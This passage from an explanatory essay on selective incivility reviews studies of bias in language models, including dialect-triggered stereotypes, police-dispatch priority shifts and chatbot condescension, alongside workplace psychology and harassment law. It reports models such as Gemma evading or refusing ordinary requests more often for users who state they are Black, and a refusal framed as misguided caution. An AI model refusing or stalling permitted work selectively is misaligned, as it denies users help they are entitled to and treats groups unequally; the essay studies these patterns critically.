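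The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about feedback, since the two models may differ in other ways. Eloundou and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing the same OpenAI models before and after the last stage of training. Gender stereotypes linked to names were roughly 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. So this kind of training can greatly reduce bias, at least when a name signals the group, but we can't conclude from this test that it also reduces bias triggered by dialect.

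*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 16 of 19 models rated speakers of African American English as less intelligent, and 18 rated them as more toxic. Of 304 comparisons, 121 were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most were therefore inconclusive, but far more were significant than would be expected by chance.

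Biased text can also have a friendly tone. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written text contained stereotypes about how African Americans grow up but expressed them very positively, more so than the human-written comparison text. A screen for hostility would flag little of this text.

### When the right answer is unclear

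Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as assistants to police dispatchers. The models read a transcript of an emergency call and chose one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialist one. There were 15 calls, each in two versions that differed in a single detail. Depending on the call, one version had a person in Islamic dress or with a Muslim name, a woman instead of a man, or a suspect whom the caller described as Black. Each model classified each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 classifications.

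Six of the calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing. In these, the detail changed the priority by an average of 0.015 levels, up or down. In the other nine, such as a call about a man loitering near a monument, the average change was 0.207 levels. All 34 changes of half a level or more came from these nine calls.

This resembles what the theory of aversive racism predicts, that people discriminate mainly when the right decision is unclear. But the theory attributes the pattern to a wish to look fair, and a model could produce it without any such wish, because a bias of constant size changes only close decisions. Suppose a model scores each priority level and picks the highest, and a Muslim name adds 0.5 to the score for "urgent". If a stabbing scores 9 for "urgent" and 3 for "routine", the name makes no difference. If an abandoned bag scores 5.0 for "urgent" and 5.2 for "routine",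 the name changes the answer to "urgent".

Part of the 0.207 may also be noise. Each call began and ended with randomly chosen phrases such as "Hi, can you hear me?", and these could change a model's answer when two levels were close. If a model were equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring levels, and its 30 answers to each version varied independently, chance alone would produce an average change of about 0.10. The researchers used the same phrases for both versions, which should make the noise smaller than that. They also seem to have noticed the split between clear and unclear calls only after seeing the results, so someone should repeat the test with calls sorted in advance.

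Changes are harder to attribute to noise when they go in the same direction across many models. The table shows the average change in priority for five of the unclear calls.

| Call | Detail added or changed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a bag in a subway station | Islamic dress or Muslim name | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man loiters near a monument | Islamic dress or Muslim name | −0.233 | −0.261 |
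| Stranger follows the caller home | Victim is a woman, not a man | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| Man follows the caller home | Suspect described as Black | −0.220 | −0.110 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Suspect described as Black | +0.116 | +0.062 |

The two Mandarin figures for race could be due to chance. The other eight are statistically significant, but they are probably less certain than the tests indicate. The researchers had switched off the models' randomness, so repeating a call with the same opening and closing phrases added little new information.

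The directions of these effects don't fit a simple account of prejudice. A few models treated the loitering man as much less of a threat when he was described as wearing Islamic dress, and Claude lowered the call's priority by 1.67 levels in English. If the models had merely learned that Muslims are dangerous, they should have treated him as more of a threat. In the call about a man following someone home, 7 of the 11 models responded less urgently in English when the man was described as Black. The researchers suggest that developers have worked especially hard on how models respond to race.

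It is also hard to say who is treated worse. Giving a call lower priority may spare an innocent Black man an encounter with armed police, or it may leave a frightened caller waiting. Incivility is easier to judge, because a belittling reply to a question about a receipt benefits nobody.

### Stating an identity or signalling it

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared two ways a prompt can indicate a user's background. They gave Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, two small models that anyone can download, 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and asked for a one-sentence response. In some prompts, the user stated that he was a white, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Other prompts did not describe the user, and the request was written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

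Qwen never refused. Gemma refused a user who said he was Black 7.5 percentage points more often than one who said he was white. Nearly all of these refusals were mild evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. This is an easily deniable way of being unhelpful, because the sentences really were unfinished. But for 706 of the sentences, Gemma responded properly to some versions of the user and not to others.

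The difference nearly vanished when dialect signalled the identity. Gemma evaded about 29% of the requests from the self-described Black man but only 5% of those in African American English. Writing in dialect didn't help, though, since Gemma also evaded only 4% of the plain requests in standard English. Across the white and Singaporean descriptions combined, it evaded about 19% of requests. So most of the increase came from adding any description, and describing the user as Black raised the rate further.

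The models were also more guarded with users who stated their identity than with users who wrote in dialect. When asked about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., they gave users who said they were Black or Singaporean vague phrases such as "legal trouble", but told users who wrote in dialect that he had been convicted of corruption. On average, however, the effect was tiny. A classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply was negative about its subject was 0.005 lower for a user who said he was Black than for the white user, and 0.006 higher for one who wrote in African American English. Bluntness about a politician also doesn't show that a model was rude to the user who asked.

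How a model learns about a group seems to matter in other studies too. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, models praised African Americans when given the group's name but insulted them when given text in their dialect. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful stereotypes about twice as often when ChatGPT's memory supplied the user's name as when it came from a profile the user had written.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the least affected of the 11 models in the police dispatch test, where the transcripts described people openly. But in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, dialect significantly affected 15 of the model's 16 kinds of judgement, more than for any other model. The tasks also differed, so the way the text signalled a person's group may not fully explain the contrast. Still, a company that used the result of one test to predict the other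 would have badly misjudged the model.

### Reasons for doubt

Someone who thinks the problem is exaggerated could point out that the most realistic study found the least bias. Eloundou and colleagues used real requests and found minute disparities. The largest effects came from village biographies and from trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. Courts don't decide cases on a tweet alone, and few users introduce themselves as "Black Male and a Sales Executive".

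This is a fair objection to the size of the effects, but not to their existence. An artificial test can isolate a cause that is hard to see in ordinary use, as the baseball caps did in the job application experiment. To measure how often that cause operates, researchers need conversations in which people write as they normally do. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) comes closer to this by using recorded interviews with speakers of the dialect. One of its two tasks tests whether models adapt to such a speaker or continue in mainstream English.

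Some models also favour groups one might expect them to treat worse. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Alex Tamkin and others in which being a woman raised the odds of a favourable decision by about 34%. If a man had a 50% chance of a yes, a woman would have had about 57%. Of the eight less prestigious varieties in Fleisig and colleagues' study, African American English was among those that received the least demeaning replies. The replies to it were also no more stereotyping than replies to standard English. The researchers wondered whether OpenAI had worked specifically on that dialect.

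Training may leave one prejudice intact, remove another and reverse a third, so testers can't assume that a model will copy the prejudices of the society that produced its training data. A test that looks only for worse treatment of women would miss a chatbot that condescends to men, which would also be selective incivility.

### Can a model be uncivil if it intends nothing?

None of these studies shows that a model intends to belittle anyone. That matters because Andersson and Pearson, writing about employees, defined incivility as low-intensity behaviour that breaks a norm of mutual respect, with ambiguous intent to harm.

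Low intensity readily applies to chatbots because it describes the remark, not the speaker. "You'll need to attach the receipt, obviously" is equally mild whether a person or a chatbot writes it. The "Well shucks" refusal is too openly mocking to count as incivility from either.

The norm of mutual respect needs some adjustment for chatbots, since users probably do not owe them courtesy. But people still expect decent treatment from whoever or whatever answers their questions. A model's replies to other users also provide a standard. If it normally answers questions about travel forms plainly, a sarcastic answer departs from that standard.

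The definition of incivility is hard to apply to language models because it requires ambiguous intent to harm. If a model can't intend anything, then on a strict reading its condescension isn't incivility.

Arguably, a system intends a result, in a thin sense, if it finds another way to reach it when the first is blocked. Researchers could test for this by training a model not to mock users' English and checking whether it started to belittle the same people in other ways. If it did, "intent" would begin to seem like the right word, but if the mockery simply stopped, it was probably a habit the model had picked up from text.

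None of the explanations that Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer involves an aim to harm. A model may have learned prejudices from its training data. Human raters may have rewarded answers that matched their own mistaken beliefs. Training may also have made the model refuse rather than risk misleading someone who seems unlikely to understand. If that last explanation is right, the village refusal was misguided caution, similar to the condescension of a well-meaning colleague.

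Even if the model has no intentions, its developers can, since they choose the training data, decide which disparities to test for and release the product. If they never look for condescension towards less educated users, they are at most careless. Developers who find it and release the model unchanged have at least accepted it, though that is not the same as wanting to insult anyone.

Selective incivility, when defined by rates, applies to chatbots more easily than incivility does, because a disparity between groups doesn't depend on anyone's intent. It seems reasonable to use the term for chatbots as long as it describes how they treat groups of users without implying intent.

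The usual denials apply differently to a chatbot, however. Martin, the chair who cut off Amina, could say that he hadn't meant to be rude, and it would matter to her whether that was true. A developer can always say that a chatbot meant no disrespect, and this is probably true, but it doesn't help the users who were belittled. Asking the model about its attitudes doesn't help either, because GPT-4 described African Americans only in positive terms while associating their dialect with laziness. But "it would have said that to anyone" is much easier to check for a chatbot than for Martin, because a tester can put the same question to the model a thousand times as different people but can't rerun Martin's meeting.

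## Who is in a position to prove a pattern of slights?

The woman who got the belittling answer about her train fare never saw the plain answer that her colleague sent to the man. Even if this colleague has written to women this way for years, each woman has only his messages to her as evidence. The company's email system may contain evidence of a pattern that none of the people harmed can see.

### What the target can know

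*Antecedents and Consequences of Attributions to Discrimination* (Major, Quinton and McCoy, 2002) defines attributional ambiguity as uncertainty about whether the treatment one gets reflects what one deserves or other people's prejudice against one's group. For example, a woman who fails to get a job may wonder whether she interviewed badly or the interviewer has a low opinion of women. Everybody has to guess at other people's motives, but members of groups with well-known negative stereotypes have one more explanation to consider. Social pressure against voicing prejudice makes the guess harder, because prejudiced people also learn to sound friendly.

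The uncertainty itself causes problems. If Amina can't tell whether Martin cut her off because she was rambling or because she is a Black woman, she doesn't know whether shorter explanations would help. Watching for further signs also takes attention she needs for her work.

Crocker, Voelkl and colleagues (1991), in *Social Stigma*, tested how people react when prejudice is an available explanation. In their first experiment, with 59 women, those who got negative feedback from a man with prejudiced views blamed his prejudice and felt less depressed than those who got it from an unprejudiced man. In the second, 38 Black and 45 white students got feedback from a white evaluator who either could or couldn't see them. Being seen protected the Black students' self-esteem from negative feedback but hurt it when the feedback was positive, perhaps because they couldn't be sure they had earned the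 praise. These results are only suggestive, because each condition had only about ten Black students.

If obvious prejudice is easier to bear than possible prejudice, deniable slights could damage self-esteem more than open insults. Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major predicted this in 1989, and the experiment with women fits the prediction. But Major and colleagues call the later evidence inconsistent. They argue that blaming one bad event on prejudice can protect self-esteem when the prejudice is clear, but that people who see themselves as constant victims of prejudice typically have lower self-esteem.

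Knowing how other people were treated can remove much of the ambiguity, but targets of incivility seldom know this. Major and colleagues describe two studies in which participants imagined that a professor had refused to let them into a full class. Participants blamed themselves most if he had admitted everyone else who asked, and least if he had admitted only people of the other sex. The refusal was the same each time, so the difference must come from the information about others.

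Many women conclude that incivility is biased without proof of a pattern. *Do women perceive incivility from men as selective?* (Lopez-Alvarez, Cardador and Restubog, 2024) found in two studies that working women saw incivility from men as gender bias. Women who saw it that way were more likely to confront or report the man than to avoid him, though this sometimes depended on how often he was rude. An earlier conference abstract by the same researchers, *Is Gender Bias at Play in the Perception of Selective Incivility* (2023), reports that the workgroup context did not affect how women saw the incivility.

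These studies show how women interpret rudeness, but not whether their interpretations are correct. Like the Black senders who emailed public offices, a woman could be right about the pattern but wrong about most of the incidents. She might also overlook bias in slights from other women, who were a larger source of incivility than men in research by Gabriel, Butts and colleagues.

### More suspicion or better evidence?

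Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect things like faint tones, offers a way to separate vigilance from accuracy. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, apply it to discrimination. In their model, the evidence that an observer sees varies along a bell curve, with a higher average for discriminatory acts than for innocent ones. The gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. The observer suspects discrimination whenever the evidence exceeds a personal threshold, c. If the average for innocent acts is 0, then:

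- share of discriminatory acts detected = Φ(d′ − c)
- share of innocent acts wrongly suspected = Φ(−c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An observer with d′ = 1 and c = 0.5 detects 69% of discriminatory acts and wrongly suspects 31% of innocent ones. If she becomes more suspicious and lowers c to 0, the figures rise to 84% and 50%. If better evidence raises d′ to 2 and she sets c at 1, she still detects 84% but wrongly suspects only 16%. Telling staff to be more alert to bias therefore produces more false accusations as well as more detections, whereas a record of how a manager treats everyone can improve both figures.

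Jakob and colleagues tested the model in five studies, mostly by asking participants to flag suspicious decisions about pay rises. Participants first learned which performance scores earned a rise, which gave them a standard of fairness that few targets of incivility have. They were more likely to suspect bias when a decision matched the familiar picture of discrimination, such as a company denying a woman a rise. Harm had a large effect on how readily they suspected bias but only a small effect on how well they detected it. If this carries over to incivility, people will want more evidence of bias for a slight than for a lost pay rise, because the slight does less harm.

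### What bystanders notice

A colleague who attends all of Martin's meetings sees how he treats other people, so she can judge better than Amina whether he would have cut off anyone else too. But she may prefer not to notice. In three studies, Gloor and colleagues examined how bystanders interpret disrespect towards women at work.

A study surveyed 336 early-career academics in Switzerland twice, a year apart, using the same questions. Those who identified more strongly with their university at the start reported noticing slightly less gender-based incivility towards female colleagues a year later (a standardised effect of −0.12). Noticing such incivility didn't predict lower identification later, so disillusionment doesn't seem to explain the link.

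The second study was an experiment with 410 American employees. Half wrote about what attached them to their employer, and half about what made them feel detached. They then read three scenes in which a man interrupted, yelled at or undermined a woman at their own workplace. Those who had written about attachment rated the scenes as weaker evidence of discrimination, by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. The researchers assigned the writing tasks at random, so the difference can't be due to fairer employers inspiring more loyalty.

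In the third study, 504 people recalled an incident they had witnessed. When they recalled ambiguous disrespect, each extra point of identification with their employer was associated with 0.31 points less perceived discrimination. When they recalled clearer discrimination, identification was not significantly related to perceived discrimination, and loyal employees reported intervening more. This suggests that loyal staff could be useful allies once they see convincing evidence. But the difference between the ambiguous and clear cases was only just significant in this study, and not significant overall in the second. The clear scenes in the second study also included remarks such as "girl talk", so they weren't group-neutral slights.

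Relying on women to notice slights would be unwise. Women in the second study by Gloor and colleagues reported no more selective incivility in their own workplaces than men did, although they rated the scenes 0.34 points higher. Similarly, when Sinclair (2021) asked 240 people to read about a condescending co-worker, women reacted more strongly than men and were more willing to help.

Even a bystander who keeps count can misread the numbers. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people expect equal numbers in whatever group they see, and overlook figures they aren't shown, even when they could work them out. If Martin cut off ten men and ten women last month, but men spoke 150 times and women 50 times, the equal counts make him look even-handed even though he cut off 7% of the men's contributions and 20% of the women's.

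### Why a complaints file doesn't show a rate

An employer could collect evidence that no single employee sees, but complaints procedures usually handle one incident at a time. Someone names a person, a date and a remark, and an investigator decides whether the remark broke a rule. Nobody reports the meetings in which men weren't interrupted, so the file contains slights but not how many times a slight could have happened.

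Most people who experience misconduct at work never complain formally, according to *To complain or not to complain*, and the ambiguity of incivility makes them more reluctant. Groups may also differ in what they tolerate. Of the 607 employees in that study, Australian men were less tolerant of mistreatment than Australian women or Singaporeans of either sex. If the women in a firm experienced 300 slights a year and the men 200, but women reported one in 100 and men one in 50, the firm would receive three complaints from women and four from men, and might conclude that men were treated worse.

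To find a pattern, an employer would have to survey all staff about the same acts or sample ordinary meetings. By the sample size formula used for chatbots, distinguishing interruption rates of 15% and 10% takes about 680 contributions each from women and men. If each group speaks 20 times in a weekly meeting, collecting them would take 34 weeks, and longer if a few people do most of the talking. The employer could act on the result without punishing Martin for any particular interruption, for instance by changing how he runs meetings.

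### What American law requires

In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), a man said that male co-workers on an oil platform had sexually assaulted him and threatened him with rape. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans discrimination at work, can cover harassment by someone of the same sex. The employer's side had warned that this would turn the law into "a general civility code for the American workplace". The Court disagreed, since the harassment must still be discrimination because of sex and must be severe or pervasive enough that a reasonable person would find the workplace hostile or abusive.

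The first requirement needn't defeat a claim of selective incivility, because the Court said that a claimant may offer direct evidence of how the harasser treated both sexes. Amina could in principle answer "I'd have done that to anyone" with a count of interruptions. The second requirement is the larger obstacle, because long-standing precedent, quoted in the National Law Review, requires the workplace to be "permeated with discriminatory intimidation, ridicule, and insult". The word "pervasive" allows for small acts that add up, but a few dozen interruptions in a year would probably not be enough.

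*Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) made it easier to sue over other kinds of unequal treatment. The St. Louis police moved Sergeant Jatonya Muldrow from an intelligence unit to a uniformed job, where she kept her rank and pay but lost her take-home car and regular hours. Lower courts rejected her claim because they didn't consider the harm significant. The Supreme Court ruled that she needed to show only "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of her employment. The ruling helps an employee whose manager gives her the worst shifts more than one whose manager is merely curt.

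American appeals courts disagree about whether *Muldrow* also lowers the standard for proving harassment. Bloomberg Government's *Nonprofit Worker Disability Harassment Suit Fails New Harm Test* (2025) reports that the Sixth Circuit now requires only "some harm", though the worker in that case still lost. Days later, the Tenth Circuit kept the "severe or pervasive" test, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Harassment Test Unchanged by SCOTUS ‘Discrete Act’ Harm Case* (2025). The Tenth Circuit (2025) opinion describes an internal Army investigation that had already found gender discrimination, so even an official finding of bias may not be enough to meet that test. A lawyer's blog post, *How does Muldrow affect discriminatory hostile work environment claims?* (2026), still described a split in March 2026.

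Employers have meanwhile lost their main official guide on harassment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 on 22 January 2026 to rescind its 2024 guidance and announced the decision the next day (EEOC, 2026). Michigan Public (2026) reports that the commission skipped the usual public comment period. Boyle (2026), in *Federal*, explains that a court had already struck down the sections on sexual orientation and gender identity, and that the underlying law against harassment hasn't changed.

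The EEOC is also one of the few bodies that could compare rates across a whole workforce. But it has abandoned long-standing tools for investigating systemic discrimination, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency denies issuing order halting all federal class discrimination* (2026). Lawyers for federal employees say at least five group complaints have stalled for months, in addition to one by prison guards. The agency says a judge paused the guards' case by mistake. The employment law firm Littler (2026) counts about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues nationwide in the year to September 2026.

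### Should the threshold be lower?

With a lower threshold, judges would have to rule on everyday manners, such as whether "I think we've got the idea" was brisk or rude. In the *Oncale* opinion's example, a football coach smacks a player on the buttocks as the player runs onto the field, but the same act would be abusive if the coach did it to his secretary. Employers afraid of lawsuits might also start recording everyone's small talk.

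Lower thresholds could punish people for slights that had nothing to do with bias, too. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If she has no evidence about a particular slight except the two groups' rates, the excess share must be above one half:

(p₁ − p₂) / p₁ > 1/2, which means p₁ > 2p₂

So her group's rate would have to be more than double the other group's. Neither the emails to public offices nor the Oakland traffic stops showed a disparity that large.

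But this is a reason to require strong evidence, not proof of serious harm. Employees can prove a pattern without identifying which slights were biased, and they can sometimes prove a disparity in small slights beyond reasonable doubt. In *Muldrow*, the Supreme Court reasoned that discriminating against people means treating them worse, and that fear of a flood of lawsuits couldn't justify adding a requirement of significant harm to the statute. A sensible compromise would let employees complain about minor but well-documented disparities and would keep the remedies proportionate, such as an order to change how a manager runs meetings.

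Britain's Equality Act 2010 is closer to this. It defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to a characteristic such as sex or race that violates someone's dignity or creates a hostile or degrading environment, on purpose or not. Tribunals consider whether the conduct could reasonably have that effect, but the Act doesn't require it to be severe or pervasive. The Act also addresses deniability. If a claimant proves facts that would point to discrimination without another explanation, the employer loses unless it proves that it didn't discriminate. Martin could still say that he was watching the clock, but his employer would need evidence that he was.

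### One reply and no comparison

A woman using a chatbot is in a worse position than Amina, because no colleagues are present and she doesn't know what the chatbot tells men. When it says "You'll need to attach the receipt, obviously", she can't tell whether she asked a silly question, got that wording by chance, or is using a chatbot that talks this way to women.

She can at least start a new conversation as "John", which Amina can't do. But if she asks ten times under each name, the chance that all 20 replies will be polite is (0.97 × 0.99)¹⁰, or about 67%, at the earlier example's rates of 3% for women and 1% for men. Users could pool their screenshots, but people mostly share replies that annoyed them, so the collection would have the same fault as a complaints file.

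The company that provides the chatbot may have millions of conversations, enough to detect a very small disparity, but it often doesn't know which groups its users belong to. It could guess their sex from their names or their race from their dialect, but that would create sensitive records that users never agreed to and that a hacker or hostile government could misuse.

Wrong guesses also distort the result. Suppose there are as many women as men and the provider guesses correctly for 80% of each. Users it labels as women will get condescending replies 2.6% of the time (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1%), and those it labels as men 1.4%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, which a provider with enough data can still detect. The problem is worse if the provider guesses from writing style and the chatbot gives condescending replies to people who write hesitantly, because men who write that way will be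 counted as women and the disparity will look larger than it is.

To avoid guessing people's groups, a provider could ask volunteers to state theirs and have a separate organisation keep that information and share only the rates. Or the provider could replay real requests with different names attached, as OpenAI did in its fairness study, though this misses bias triggered by writing style.

Outside auditors can run matched pairs cheaply and without knowing anything about real users. But they have to guess what users ask and how users reveal who they are, and the version they test may lack the memory and settings real users have.

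An auditor and a provider could learn more together than either could alone. Suppose an auditor finds that writing in a certain dialect raises the rate of condescending replies by 3 percentage points. The provider may never have tested for this effect, but only the provider knows that 200,000 of its daily replies go to people who write that way. Together they can estimate that the dialect causes 200,000 × 0.03 = 6,000 extra condescending replies a day.

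### Who can answer which denial?

Martin could say that he wasn't rude, that he didn't mean it, or that he would have done it to anyone. A provider can make similar denials on behalf of its chatbot. The table shows which records could rebut each denial.

| Who | "That wasn't rude" | "Nobody meant any harm" | "Anyone would have got the same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at work | Her messages, and colleagues' accounts of what is normal there | Rarely, unless he admitted it | Only by pooling records with colleagues |
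| Bystander | Notes on how people usually behave in those meetings | Only if he confided in them | A count of slights and of chances to speak, for both groups |
| Employer | Conduct rules, recordings and past complaints | Earlier warnings that he ignored | Emails, rotas, meeting samples and surveys of all staff |
| Chatbot user | The whole conversation | No records | Too few replies |
| Provider | Logs of how the model usually answers | Internal test results and decisions about them | Logs with users' groups, or replayed requests |
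| Outside auditor | Ratings by people who read the replies | No records, unless the provider shares them | Matched pairs |

For a chatbot, the evidence about harm concerns what its developers knew, which internal test reports can show but the model's replies can't.

Employers and providers hold the best records and have the most to lose from a bad result. Their staff may also be slow to recognize one if loyalty makes them as forgiving of ambiguous evidence as it made the bystanders. Employers and providers could reduce both problems by letting outsiders choose the comparison in advance and publish the rates whatever the result.
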